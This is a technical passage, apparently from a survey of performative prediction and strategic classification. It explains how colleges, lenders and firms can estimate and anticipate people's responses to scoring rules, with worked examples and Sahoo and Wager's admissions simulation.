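The two sides are equal for each person, so they have the same distribution across the population. The method calculates the left side from the later data and the right side from the earlier data, then searches for the h that brings their distributions as close together as possible. It measures closeness by *optimal transport*, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

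For instance, suppose costs are quadratic, the benefit is the score, and the college puts a weight of 1 on a test. If the average test score rises from 1.00 to 1.25, the averages match when 1.25c − 1 = 1.00c, so the cost c is 4. With other benefit functions, the estimated cost also depends on the shape of the distribution.

The method assumes that people with the same raw features respond in the same way, so it can't represent two applicants with the same grades and raw test score who respond differently because only one has a tutor. This is a serious limitation, because the experiment in Kenya suggests that such differences account for much of the damage from manipulation. The method may also need a lot of data. The guaranteed bound on its error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the number of features, so with nine features, halving the bound takes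 512 times as much data.

Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues tested the method on real credit records with simulated responses. When they assumed the wrong benefit function, the estimated costs were also wrong, but the predicted responses were still about right. The errors in benefits and costs offset each other because behaviour depends only on how the two compare. Predictions got worse for models with much larger weights, which would move people into ranges where the data are sparse. In a test with several features, the rule based on estimated costs approached the best possible rule as the number of deployed models grew. The simulated people had the kind of costs the method assumes, so these results are weak evidence about real borrowers.

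### When people choose among a few actions

Some responses are closer to a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to take a training course. In *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2025) let the cost of each action vary randomly between people. They assume that the model affects the data only by changing how many people choose each action.

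When people choose only whether to act, the share who act equals the share whose cost of acting is below the extra benefit. Suppose an employer hires everyone who scores above a threshold, and a job is worth 100. If trained workers have an 80 percent chance of clearing the threshold and untrained workers have a 30 percent chance, training is worth 50. If 40 percent of workers train, then 40 percent have a cost below 50. Suppose that at another threshold training is worth 40 and 30 percent train. The employer can then predict that between 30 and 40 percent would train if training were worth 45, whatever the shape of the cost distribution. If training were worth 70, the employer could predict only that at least 40 percent would train.

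This approach allows for unobserved differences in costs, and for responses that improve the outcome itself, since training can make people more productive. The employer can again be wrong about the benefit, as long as the share who train rises with the benefit it assumes. But the employer needs to know how scores and outcomes are distributed for each action, and these distributions must stay the same when the threshold changes.

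*Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) also uses the fact that people can respond in only a limited number of ways. It replaces the full distribution map with a differentiable classifier, so an institution can improve its policy by following a gradient.

### When one person's response affects another's

Random payments to individuals measure how each person responds when everyone else's behaviour stays the same. People may respond differently when a new model applies to the whole population, just as the effect of a small tuition trial can differ from that of a national subsidy.

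Suppose the marginal cost of raising a test score by d points is 4d + m, where m is the average rise among all applicants. The cost increases with m because tutors charge more when demand is high. If the college runs a small trial that offers a few applicants a reward of 1 per point, m stays at zero and they raise their scores by 0.25 points. If every applicant gets the same reward, d equals m, so 1 = 4m + m and scores rise by only 0.20 points. A prediction based on costs estimated from the trial would overstate this response by a quarter.

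*Strategic Classification with Externalities* (2025) treats people whose responses affect one another as players in a game, and gives conditions under which the game has a single equilibrium. An institution with a model of such a game can calculate how the equilibrium changes with β. Let F(x, β) = 0 stand for all the conditions that hold in equilibrium, here that everyone's marginal benefit equals their marginal cost. Since F stays at zero when β changes,

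dx/dβ = −(∂F/∂x)⁻¹ × ∂F/∂β

In the example, F is 5m − β, so the derivative is 1/5. With thousands of people, the institution finds the equilibrium once and then solves a system of linear equations, which is much less work than recomputing the equilibrium for every small change in the weights. A college with limited places can add the capacity constraint to F and the threshold to x. The solution then includes ds/dβ, which the college can use to calculate the equilibrium gradient without changing anyone's threshold.

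An institution's own decisions can also change costs over time. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that made admission tests optional during the pandemic. Demand for test preparation fell, and so did its price, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. A college's pre-pandemic estimate of the cost of raising a test score would have been wrong a few years later. Alhanouti and colleagues propose choosing this year's weights to guard against the worst costs that those weights might lead to next year. In their simulations, this reduced performance in the first year and improved it in the second.

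### The risk of assuming the wrong behaviour

A cost model can be much more precise than the other methods. Payments can be large without affecting who gets a loan, so the response is easier to distinguish from noise. One set of estimates then covers every combination of weights, whereas a finite difference describes only the models near the current one. But both advantages depend on the assumed form of the response. If that form is wrong, a precise estimate can lead an institution to make a large change in the wrong direction.

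Jagadeesan and colleagues criticize the common assumption that people know the rule exactly and always choose their best response to it. They show that, under a broad range of conditions, this assumption leads to the threshold that places the greatest burden on qualified people. Suppose a lender can make any number of loans and wants to approve everyone with a raw score above 3, where raw scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. If everyone can raise their score by up to 3.16 points and does so whenever it gets them a loan, the lender should set its threshold at 6.16. Everyone with a raw score above 3 will reach it and nobody else will, so the lender expects no mistakes, but good borrowers with raw scores between 3 and 6.16 have to raise their scores to get a loan they already deserved.

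If only a fifth of people respond, this threshold turns away four fifths of those with raw scores between 3 and 6.16, or 25 percent of all applicants. Leaving the threshold at 3 would have wrongly approved only 6 percent. Jagadeesan and colleagues recommend assuming noisier responses, which better match the smooth distributions of scores that institutions observe.

An institution can limit the error from wrong cost estimates by using the cost model to choose its first weights and then refitting on the data those weights produce. In the 2020 simulation, one refit reduced the error of the rule based on wrong costs from 10.8 to 4.4, and a second reduced it to 2.5. Two refits starting from an ordinary regression reduced the error only to 8.4.

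## Checking what the data can identify

A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. More data make an estimate more precise, but an analyst can't use them to distinguish between two explanations that fit equally well. Before running any regression, the analyst can check whether a quantity is identified by looking for a second explanation that would produce the same records but a different forecast. It makes sense to check first whether the model has ever varied, because little else can be learned if it hasn't.

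### Data from a single model

Suppose a school predicts each student's risk of dropping out and tutors those at high risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that if such a system works, it tends to make its own predictions false. If the school predicts a 60 percent risk for some students, tutors them, and then sees 30 percent drop out, it can't tell whether the tutoring halved the risk or the prediction was too high.

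Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out when records of past predictions can settle such questions. They assume that the model affects a person's outcome only through the prediction that person gets, and that features don't respond at all. Even then, records from one model are usually not enough. Suppose a lender predicts that each borrower will cost it 0.5 × debt, and charges more interest when the prediction is higher. Higher interest makes repayment harder, so true losses are

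loss = 0.2 × debt + 0.6 × prediction

In the records, losses always equal 0.5 × debt, and the lender's predictions look perfect. Debt alone, with no effect of interest, would explain these losses just as well as the true formula. If the lender doubled every prediction, losses would be 0.8 × debt under the true formula but still 0.5 × debt under the debt-only explanation.

Predictions can stand in for variation in the model in three situations:

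- The predictions contain some randomness, for example because the lender adds noise to protect privacy. Borrowers with the same debt then get different predictions, and comparing them gives the effect. If the noise is never more than 0.05, the lender can evaluate only new models whose predictions stay within 0.05 of the old ones.
- The prediction formula is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. If the lender predicts 0.5 × debt + 0.1 × debt², losses become 0.5 × debt + 0.06 × debt². As long as the direct effect of debt is a straight line, the curve must come from the predictions, and 0.06/0.1 gives the correct effect of 0.6. If the direct effect is itself curved, this answer is wrong and nothing in the records reveals it.
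- The predictions fall into a few classes. If the lender has only two interest rates, losses jump where the rate changes, and the jump measures the effect of the rate on borrowers there. It applies to other borrowers only if the rate affects everybody equally.

In simulations based on American census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues gave a forecasting model the old predictions as an extra input. The extra input prevented the failure when one of these conditions held, but made forecasts for a new scoring model worse when none did. The lender can use any of this only if it has recorded its predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also advise changing the scoring model only in small steps, because conclusions about models very different from the current one rely more on assumptions.

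A college whose applicants know the weights can't use predictions in this way, because its applicants' features change along with the model. It needs data from more than one set of weights. A past reform provides such data, but the response is mixed with the effects of whatever else changed. Suppose average test scores rise from 1.00 to 1.15 in the year the college raises the weight on the test. If scores were already rising by 0.05 a year, the response is 0.10, unless the trend changed or a common shock hit that year. If scores began climbing before the announcement, or rose similarly among applicants to colleges that kept their old weights, something other than the reform may be raising them. Subtracting the rise at those colleges removes changes common to both groups of applicants, but this works badly if the same students apply to both kinds of college.

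### Raw features and the ease of changing them

Suppose a college puts a weight of 1 on a test and an applicant reports a score of 12. The raw score may be 10, with 2 points added by tutoring, or it may be 11, with 1 point added. These two applicants look identical now but would respond differently to other weights:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score 10, adds 2 points per unit of weight | 10 | 12 | 14 |
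| Raw score 11, adds 1 point per unit of weight | 11 | 12 | 13 |

Doubling the weight would put the applicant with the lower raw score ahead. The college can't predict this from a single cross-section, because any set of reports could come from high raw scores and little effort or from low raw scores and a lot of effort. An analyst who has only such data should fit them under both assumptions. If both fit equally well but give different forecasts, the difference comes from the assumptions.

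If a person's response is linear and nothing else changes, observing them under two weights separates the two parts. Observing different people under randomly assigned weights gives only averages. When their reports are regressed on the weights, the intercept is the average raw score and the slope is the average ease of changing it. For the two applicants in the table, the intercept is 10.5 and the slope is 1.5. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) uses this regression as the first stage of the method it proposes.

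Averages don't reveal who finds it easy, but the spread of reports can help. With a weight of β,

variance of reports = Var(z) + 2β × Cov(z, ease) + β² × Var(ease)

This expression has three unknowns, so three different weights are enough to find them. In the table, the variance is 0.25 at a weight of 0, zero at 1, and 0.25 at 2. Solving gives a covariance of −0.25, so applicants with lower raw scores find it easier to add points. Luck in the results would increase only the first term.

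A college needs this separation to predict responses from costs, and payments for changing one behaviour at a time can provide it. The college doesn't need it to estimate a policy gradient by randomizing weights and thresholds. Sahoo and Wager's regressions measure only the combined effect, so raw features and costs can remain unobserved and be related in any way.

### Treatment effects that change with targeting

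Running a randomized trial of the treatment itself does not always let an institution avoid modelling behaviour. The institution could treat people at random, find which groups benefit, and then treat only those groups. *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (Munro, 2020) shows why this can fail. Once people learn which features lead to treatment, different people have those features, and the effects measured in the trial no longer apply.

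Munro mentions a promotion on the shopping site Alibaba for customers who had left a product in their cart for 24 hours. Customers increasingly left items in their carts that they might otherwise have bought at once. A simplified version has two equally common types of customer. Always-buyers buy with or without a coupon, so giving them one cuts the firm's profit from $10 to $5. Reluctant buyers never buy at full price but buy 75 percent of the time with a coupon, which raises average profit from zero to $3.75. Without coupons, only the reluctant buyers leave products in their carts.

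A trial that gives coupons at random would show a gain of $3.75 per coupon among customers who wait and a loss of $5 among those who don't. A rule based on these results would give coupons to everyone who waits, which would make waiting worth $5 to an always-buyer. If the cost of waiting is spread evenly between $0 and $10, half of the always-buyers would start to wait, and the average gain among waiting customers would drop to $0.83.

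Now let π be the probability that a waiting customer gets a coupon. An always-buyer waits if the cost is below 5π, so a share π/2 of them do. The average profit per customer is

5 + 1.875π − 1.25π²

The first term is the profit with no coupons, the second is the gain from reluctant buyers, and the third is the loss from always-buyers who wait. The profit is $5.63 when every waiting customer gets a coupon, and it peaks at $5.70 when each gets one with a probability of 75 percent. Withholding some coupons discourages always-buyers from waiting, which keeps the signal informative.

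In general, a small increase in the treatment probability for people with a given feature has two effects on the average outcome:

(share with the feature) × (their average treatment effect) + (effect of people changing their features)

When all waiting customers get coupons, the first part is 0.75 × 0.83 ≈ 0.625 and the second is −1.25. The firm should therefore offer fewer coupons, even though the average coupon is profitable.

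Whether randomness helps depends on who responds. In another of Munro's examples, a firm offers a product upgrade to customers who complete a training course. Only advanced customers take the course in order to get the offer, and they are the customers the firm wants to reach, so the best rule is to make the offer to everybody who completes the course. The examples have no capacity constraint, so customers don't compete for coupons.

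Munro tested the change in behaviour on MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Respondents said how much they liked maths and could then choose to solve 2x² − 5x = 3. The analysis included the first 316 respondents in each of two waves. Everyone earned 10 cents for the survey, and in the second wave a correct answer earned a $1 bonus.

| Share answering correctly | No bonus | Bonus |
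|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 41% | 60% |
| People who like maths | 56% | 72% |
| People who don't | 29% | 48% |

The overall rise is far larger than chance would explain, because each overall figure has a standard error of 2.7 points. The rise was 3 points larger among people who don't like maths, but this difference is well within sampling error.

To calculate treatment effects, Munro imagined a planner who wants to give something, such as a calculator, to people who like maths. Munro set its value at 5 for them and −6 for everyone else. The 2022 version of *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic* reports that the average effect among people who answered correctly fell from 0.57 to 0.50 when the bonus was available. A change this small could easily be due to chance. The share of people who like maths also happened to be higher in the second wave, at 49 percent compared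 with 43 percent in the first. If it had been 46 percent in both waves, the figures in the table would imply a fall from about 0.84 to 0.17.

Munro then used the two waves to fit a simple model of how hard people find the question. Under this model, the planner should treat 66 percent of the people who answer correctly and nobody else. This figure is rough because the estimates of difficulty have large standard errors. The experiment is good evidence that a reward changes who shows a signal, but the case for a partly random rule depends on the assumed values and the fitted model.

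A planner who doesn't trust such a model can search for the best probabilities directly. Munro proposes Bayesian optimization, which works in rounds:

1. Start with a probability distribution over possible curves relating the rule to the average outcome. This distribution, a Gaussian process, treats similar rules as likely to have similar outcomes.
2. Apply one rule to everyone who arrives in the period, and record the average outcome.
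3. Update the distribution.
4. For each possible rule, add a multiple of the remaining uncertainty to the expected outcome. Use the rule with the highest total next.

For example, suppose one rule has an expected profit of 5.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 5.5 with an uncertainty of 0.2. If the planner adds twice the uncertainty to each expected profit, the totals are 5.7 and 5.9, so the planner tries the second rule, which might turn out to be much better. This method requires a smooth profit curve but allows several peaks, which could trap a search that follows a gradient. In a simulation based on the MTurk estimates, with 2,000 people per period, the average shortfall from the best rule quickly fell towards zero. However, common shocks affect this search as they do any comparison of deployments, and each additional value of the signal adds another probability to choose.

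An institution can detect the problem by keeping some randomness when it starts to target. If the firm withholds coupons from a random tenth of waiting customers, comparing them with the rest will give an average gain of about $1.03, much less than the $3.75 from the trial. The firm still has to vary the probability of giving a waiting customer a coupon to learn whether to raise or lower it, because the gain is positive even though 90 percent is above the best probability.

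### When effort changes the outcome

So far, effort has changed only what the institution measures, not the person's outcome. Sometimes it changes both. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives the example of a car insurer that offers a discount for taking a driving course. The insurer gains from people's response if the course makes them safer drivers, but otherwise it gives discounts to people whose driving hasn't improved.

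An institution can raise outcomes without knowing which features cause them. In Shavit and colleagues' model, each person's outcome is a linear function of features, some of them hidden, and costs are quadratic, so the average outcome is linear in the scoring model's weights. The institution can give a different feature a weight of 1 in each part of the population, with zero on the rest, and compare average outcomes with those under all-zero weights. Suppose a weight of 1 on the test raises the average outcome by 0.3, and a weight of 1 on grades raises it by 0.4. Among weights whose squares sum to 1, the best are 0.6 on the test and 0.8 on grades, which raise it by 0.5. These generally wouldn't be the best weights for prediction, because a feature that nobody can change may predict outcomes very well even though rewarding it doesn't improve them.

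Finding out whether a particular feature causes the outcome is harder. Harris and colleagues use the weights as an *instrument*, a source of variation that is unrelated to people's backgrounds. Suppose raising the weight on a test by 1 raises average scores by 0.25 points. If average college performance doesn't change, the extra points came from gaming. If it rises by 0.10, each extra point raises performance by 0.4. The method estimates both effects by regression and divides the effect on performance by the effect on scores.

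They tested it on simulated data based on the test scores and grades of 1,000 students. In these data, high school grades affected college grades but scores on the SAT, an admission test, did not, and disadvantaged students had lower SAT scores and lower grades in both high school and college. An ordinary regression wrongly found that 100 more SAT points raised the college grade average by about 0.05. The estimate from the instrument approached the true value of zero as the number of applicants grew.

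The method requires the weights to affect outcomes only through the recorded features. Suppose an insurer rewards low mileage and people respond by giving up night trips, which are the most dangerous. If the insurer doesn't record when people drive, the method will attribute the whole fall in accidents to lower mileage. Harris and colleagues assume that people can't change the hidden causes of their outcomes, and suggest that this assumption fits admissions better than car insurance. But in admissions, the weights also determine who gets a place. If getting a place affects the outcome, the estimated effect of the test score will be mixed with the effect of the place.

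The ratio can also be hard to interpret when people respond in different ways. Suppose half of the applicants raise their scores by 0.4 through coaching that teaches them nothing and has no effect on their enrolment. The other half raise their scores by 0.1 by studying, and gain 10 months of enrolment per point. The ratio is 2 months per point, although the average effect across applicants is 5, because the ratio gives more weight to applicants whose scores change more.

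*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, June 2026) assumes that a person who reaches new features has the same chance of a good outcome as people who already had them. If 40 percent of borrowers with a score of 3 repay and 60 percent of those with a score of 5 do, a borrower who moves from 3 to 5 is assumed to have a 60 percent chance of repaying. Under this assumption, an institution can predict outcomes under a new model from its old records and a forecast of how people will change their features. With a single feature, the threshold that produces the fewest errors is at least as high as it would be if nobody responded, and no higher than it would be if all responses were gaming.

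Random weights make it possible to test this assumption. Among applicants who report a test score of 1.25 and have a cost of 4, those with a weight of 1 had a raw score of 1.00, and those with a weight of 1.2 had a raw score of 0.95. Both groups should do equally well in college if only the final score matters, but the second group should do slightly worse if the extra points are gaming. The comparison should include only applicants who would have been admitted with either weight.

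An estimate of improvement that is correct at one threshold may not apply at another. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) treats gaming and improvement as separate actions, where improvement takes more effort but typically raises the score further. Suppose cheating adds 5 points, studying adds 10, and a place is worth the effort of either one. An applicant who is 4 points short will cheat, and one who is 8 points short will study. If the college raises the threshold by 3 points, the first applicant switches to studying and the second gives up.

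The distinction between gaming and improvement matters for some estimates and not for others:

| Estimate | Is it still valid if effort changes outcomes? |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient from randomized weights and thresholds, or from deployments | Yes, if the college waits long enough to observe the changed outcomes |
| Forecast from costs that keeps each person's old outcome | No, it leaves out the improvement |
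| Forecast that assigns each person the outcome typical of their new features | Only if the new features bring that outcome |
| Effect of one feature on the outcome | Only with a valid instrument |

### Whether people notice and believe the changes

Randomizing the weights shows how people respond to them only if people act on the weights they get. Munro's partly random rule has the same weakness. If always-buyers think every waiting customer gets a coupon, half of them will wait regardless of the true odds. The firm would then do best to give coupons to everyone who waits.

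Small changes are easy for applicants to ignore, since working out what they mean can take more effort than it is worth. The experiment then captures the full effect of scoring people differently but only part of their response. Suppose that, per unit of weight, scoring the same reports differently would raise the average outcome by 0.10 and applicants' response would lower it by 0.16, so the true model gradient is −0.06. If only a quarter of applicants react to their letters, the estimate is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, which has the wrong sign. All applicants may notice when the college later announces a large reform.

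A college can check for this by regressing reported features on the random changes in the weights. If reports don't differ between applicants with higher and lower weights, either few people noticed or the features are hard to change. A short survey asking applicants to state their weights can help distinguish these explanations. The college could also give some applicants larger changes and see whether their response per unit of weight is greater. A calculator that displays each person's score, like the one in the Kenyan experiment, makes small differences easier to see.

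Applicants who do notice may not believe the letter, especially if a friend got a different one. If all the applicants at a school compare letters and act on the average weight, the regression on individual weights will capture only a small part of their response, a twentieth with 20 applicants per school. Munro recommends using the same rule for everybody within a period, partly because people need time to learn a rule together, and suggests assigning rules to clusters as an alternative. A college could give every applicant at a school the same weights, but the estimate would be less precise. If outcomes within a school have a correlation of 0.05, assigning weights to schools of 20 raises the standard error by about 40 percent.

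Applicants may also exploit the experiment by withdrawing after a deduction and applying again in the hope of a bonus. The changes are then no longer random among those who remain. Without this, about 5,000 of 10,000 applications should have a deduction, with a standard deviation of 50, so a count of 4,800 would be a clear warning. The college can prevent the problem by making one draw per person and keeping it for any later application.

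Groups can distort an estimate more than individuals can, because one person's response hardly affects an estimate based on thousands of people. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite reports that Uber drivers coordinated to trigger surge pricing. Drivers who knew that their company was experimenting with pay could also agree to refuse lower offers, to make higher pay look necessary. A response that is concentrated among people who know one another, or that disappears when the experiment ends, would suggest this kind of coordination.

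### Spillovers that bypass the threshold

In Sahoo and Wager's model, applicants affect one another only through the threshold. Real applicants may also compete for tutors, share notes, or influence what their schools teach. Randomized deductions can't measure these effects because they change only each applicant's own threshold.

Suppose 200 applicants in a town want to take an advanced class with 100 places. The college gives half of them a higher weight on advanced classes, and they get 60 of the places instead of 50. The regression estimates that a higher weight raises the chance of taking the class from 40 to 60 percent. If everyone had the higher weight, there would still be only 100 places, so the chance would stay at 50 percent.

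The college can look for such effects by varying the share of applicants with higher weights from town to town. It then regresses outcomes on the applicant's own change in weight and the average change in the town. In the example, the two coefficients are equal and opposite, so they sum to zero, which is the correct effect of changing everyone's weight. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of towns, so it is much less precise than one based on individuals. It also misses effects that cross town borders, such as changes in the price of online tutoring.

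When the college knows what people are competing for, it may be able to treat that resource like the threshold. For instance, it could offer randomly chosen applicants a small discount on tutoring and measure how the price affects demand and outcomes. To include channels it hasn't identified, it has to compare deployments across the whole population, even though shocks that affect everyone make the comparison noisy.

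### What published thresholds reveal

Institutions often have no experiment but do have records of scores around a threshold that people know. In Colombia, households qualified for welfare programmes if they scored below a threshold on a poverty index called SISBEN. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp jump in the number of households appeared exactly at the threshold around the time local officials obtained the scoring formula. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. This is strong evidence of manipulation, and it suggests that local politicians were involved as well as households.

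Such a jump measures only how many people crossed one threshold under one formula. Suppose a smooth distribution would put 1,000 households just below the threshold and 1,000 just above it, but the records show 1,300 and 700. An analyst can estimate that about 300 households moved below the threshold, but not how many would move if the formula gave more weight to housing or if the threshold were different. A smooth distribution also doesn't prove that nobody responded. If every applicant to a college raises their test score by 0.25 points, the whole distribution shifts and no jump appears.

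Manipulation also biases the usual estimate of a programme's effect, which compares people just on either side of the threshold. Suppose the programme adds one year of schooling. Without it, children in the poorer households near the threshold would get six years, and those in the 300 households that moved would get eight. The average is then 7.46 years just below the threshold and 6 just above it, so the programme appears to add 1.46 years. Leaving out households very close to the threshold reduces this error if the manipulated scores all lie there. It is better to compare households by their scores from interviews held before anyone knew the formula, if those records exist.

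Even without manipulation, the comparison estimates the programme's effect only on households at the threshold. This effect and the density of scores there are enough to calculate ∂V/∂r. But the equilibrium gradient also depends on ∂V/∂s and how the threshold moves, and estimating the model gradient requires data from more than one set of weights.

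## Using the estimate to choose a model

A policy gradient shows a college how to improve its weights, but only in the neighbourhood of the current ones. To find a much better model, the college has to change its weights, let applicants respond, and estimate the gradient again. Sahoo and Wager do this by *gradient ascent*:

1. Deploy the weights β and keep them until the threshold settles.
2. Vary the weights and thresholds slightly across applicants, and estimate the policy gradient g.
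3. Move to β + a × g, where a is the step size.
4. Divide the new weights by their length, so that their squares again sum to 1.
5. Return to step 1.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 on the test and 0.8 on grades, the gradient is (2, −1), and a is 0.1. Step 3 gives (0.8, 0.7), which has a length of 1.063, so the new weights are 0.753 and 0.659. Any part of the gradient that points along β only changes the length of β, and step 4 undoes it. The remaining part is

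g − (β′g)β = (1.76, −1.32)

which has a length of 2.2. This *tangent gradient* is the one to watch, because it is zero at the best weights even if g is not.

Sahoo and Wager's admissions simulation takes 50 steps. If a real college needed six years for its threshold to settle and another year for the experiment at each step, 50 steps would take 350 years. A marketplace that changes its prices daily could take 50 steps in two months. A college has time for only a few steps, so it should search mostly with a cost model and use measured gradients to correct the result.

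### How far to step and when to stop

Near a peak, the gradient for a single weight is roughly −c times the distance from the peak, where c is the curvature of V. A step of size a therefore multiplies the distance by 1 − ac. If c is 2, a step size of 0.1 leaves 80 percent of the distance, 0.5 reaches the peak, and anything above 1 moves the weight further away. The college can estimate c from two successive gradients. If the gradient falls from 0.40 to 0.28 when the weight rises by 0.06, c is 2 and the peak is another 0.14 away. The gradients must be precise because the calculation uses the small difference between them.

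If the gradients are noisy and the step size is constant, the weights keep moving around the peak. Wager and Xu avoid this by shrinking the steps. In period t, their platform changes its payment by 2η/(t + 1) times the estimated gradient. η must be larger than one divided by the minimum curvature of profit, because otherwise the steps might shrink too soon to reach the peak. The platform then uses an average of all its payments, weighted by t so that the early ones count least. If profit curves downward at every permitted payment and conditions are independent from day to day, the squared error of this average after T periods falls in proportion to 1/T.

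That guarantee doesn't carry over to the college, because the policy value can't curve downward everywhere. With two features, weights of length one form a circle, and a policy value that rises to a peak on the circle must have a low point elsewhere. Sahoo and Wager test their loop only in simulations.

The college should stop when the most it could plausibly gain from another step no longer justifies taking it. A gradient that is statistically indistinguishable from zero is not enough reason to stop. In the earlier example with 20,000 applicants, the estimate was −0.04 with a standard error of 0.079, so the 95 percent interval ran from about −0.19 to 0.11. Lowering the weight by 0.1 might still raise the average outcome by 0.02, and if that gain would justify another year's experiment, the college should collect more data.

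*Policy design in experiments with unknown interference* (Viviano and Rudder, 2020) describes a field experiment that used gradients to decide how far to extend a programme. The non-profit Precision Development sent local weather forecasts to farmers in Pakistan, many of whom passed them on to others. The experiment covered more than 250,000 farmers in 25 counties. It compared counties where slightly more or slightly fewer than half of the farmers got forecasts, and later did the same around 70 percent. Reaching more farmers improved beliefs about the next day's weather at 50 percent but had almost no effect at 70 percent. Viviano and Rudder estimate that stopping at 70 percent would save about $1 million a year if the programme ran at scale in Pakistan. Stopping there would sacrifice little benefit only if the effect stays close to zero between 70 and 100 percent, where they have no measurements.

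### When there is more than one peak

The gradient is also zero at low points and at peaks that are not the highest. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that iterative methods are sure to find the best model only if the performative risk as a whole is convex, which is a strong assumption.

For example, let the weights be (cos θ, sin θ) and the policy value be 5 + cos 2θ + 0.5 cos θ. The policy value has a peak of 6.5 at weights of (1, 0) and a lower peak of 5.5 at (−1, 0). A college that starts more than 97 degrees from the best weights will climb to the lower peak, where every small change lowers the policy value. A random start has a 54 percent chance of reaching the higher peak, and with three random starts the chance that at least one reaches it is 90 percent.

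A real college would have to spend years using weights that may be poor to test each additional starting point. It can instead try many starting points in a simulation based on estimated costs, or use Bayesian optimization, and then measure the gradient only at the best candidate.

### The admissions experiment

Sahoo and Wager tested the loop on data from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, which followed American eighth graders during and after school. They used 14,915 students' test scores in four subjects, grades in five, socioeconomic status, and number of months enrolled after high school, up to August 1994.

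The rest of the experiment is simulated. To work out what the students' features would have been without incentives, Sahoo and Wager assumed that everyone had been responding to a college that weighted all nine features equally and had a threshold of 19.5. They also assumed a cost of 0.1 for changing any test score, and a cost for grades that is inversely proportional to the student's socioeconomic percentile. A student at the 80th percentile therefore finds grades four times as easy to change as one at the 20th. Raw features then follow from

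raw feature = recorded feature − φ(19.5 − score) × ⅓ / (2 × cost)

where φ is the density of luck, with a standard deviation of 1.2. By this formula, a student exactly at the threshold had added 0.55 points to each test score, and one three points away had added only 0.02. With a cost of 0.05, the 0.55 would be 1.11. The records can't show which is right, because they come from a single set of incentives. The formula also treats each recorded result as what the student aimed for, with no luck in it.

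To save computing time, Sahoo and Wager grouped the students into eight types and made every simulated applicant a copy of one of them. This makes the college's task easier than it would be in reality. With nine features, the college can usually find weights that rank eight types in any order it wants, but it couldn't do that for thousands of different students.

The college admits 30 percent of applicants, and anyone it rejects counts as zero. Sahoo and Wager compared three ways of choosing the weights:

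- Run a randomized trial of admission on a million students, who have no reason to change their features, and fit a linear regression to the effects.
- Follow the model gradient for 50 steps, with a million new students at each.
- Follow the policy gradient in the same way.

Both gradient methods used a step size of 0.1 and started from random weights. The table shows the average outcome per applicant once the threshold had settled, with the variation across ten trials.

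| Outcome to maximize | Randomized trial | Model gradient | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months enrolled | 4.02 ± 0.06 | 5.10 ± 0.14 | 5.95 ± 0.21 |
| Academic performance (average raw test score) | 2.68 ± 0.21 | 2.65 ± 0.01 | 2.77 ± 0.01 |
| Inverse of socioeconomic status | 1.63 ± 0.02 | 1.71 ± 0.01 | 2.71 ± 0.01 |

These figures come from the manuscript that Sahoo and Wager posted on 28 March 2025, five days after *Operations Research* accepted the paper. The results for enrolment are 13.4, 17.0 and 19.8 months per admitted student, out of a possible 27. The policy gradient beat the model gradient on all three outcomes (p < 0.00001), but these p-values reflect only the randomness of the simulation, not the possibility that the assumed costs are wrong.

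### Where the equilibrium gradient matters

Adding the equilibrium gradient raised the result by 17 percent for months enrolled, 5 percent for academic performance and 58 percent for the inverse of socioeconomic status. The weights from one trial help explain the differences.

| Outcome | Model gradient: average weight on tests | Model gradient: average weight on grades | Policy gradient: average weight on tests | Policy gradient: average weight on grades |
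|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months enrolled | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Academic performance | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.29 | −0.22 |
| Inverse of socioeconomic status | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.44 |

The model gradient favors any change that admits more students, so it led to positive weights on every feature for all three outcomes. For months enrolled, all nine weights were between 0.31 and 0.37, close to the equal weights of one third.

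Positive weights do little harm when the applicants with high scores are also the ones the college wants, which is roughly true for academic performance. They do a lot of harm when the college wants students whose grades tend to be low. Centring the features near the threshold would remove much of the pull towards equal weights, and the model gradient would probably do better.

In a smaller simulation by Sahoo and Wager, a college that uses the weights from a randomized trial does worse than a lottery. Half of the applicants have high raw values on two features and find both hard to change. The others have lower raw values but can change the first feature very easily. The outcome is the raw value of the first feature, so the trial leads the college to put all its weight on that feature. Only 35 percent of the applicants it admits have high raw values, compared with 50 percent under a lottery.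 The best weights, 0.345 and 0.938, rely mostly on the second feature and raise the share to 69 percent. The policy gradient found these weights. The model gradient came close, with an average shortfall of 0.04 compared with 0.19 for the trial.

### Who gets in under each outcome

In the admissions experiment, the college's choice of outcome changed the weights more than its choice of estimator. When the outcome is months enrolled, the weights from the two gradients point 48 degrees apart. With the policy gradient, changing the outcome from months enrolled to the inverse of socioeconomic status turns the weights by 138 degrees.

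The best weights for months enrolled favoured richer students (correlation with socioeconomic status 0.44). Those for the inverse of status favoured poorer students (−0.82), and those for academic performance admitted students from varied backgrounds (0.07). A more accurate estimate of the gradient can't correct for an outcome that leaves out something the college cares about, and with months enrolled it only moves the college towards richer students faster.

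The outcomes also depend on what happens to rejected applicants. The simulation gives them zero months enrolled, but in the data that measure covers any institution after high school, and many rejected students would enrol elsewhere. If richer students would do so more often than poorer ones, admitting them adds fewer months than it does in the simulation, and the best weights for total enrolment might favour poorer students more.

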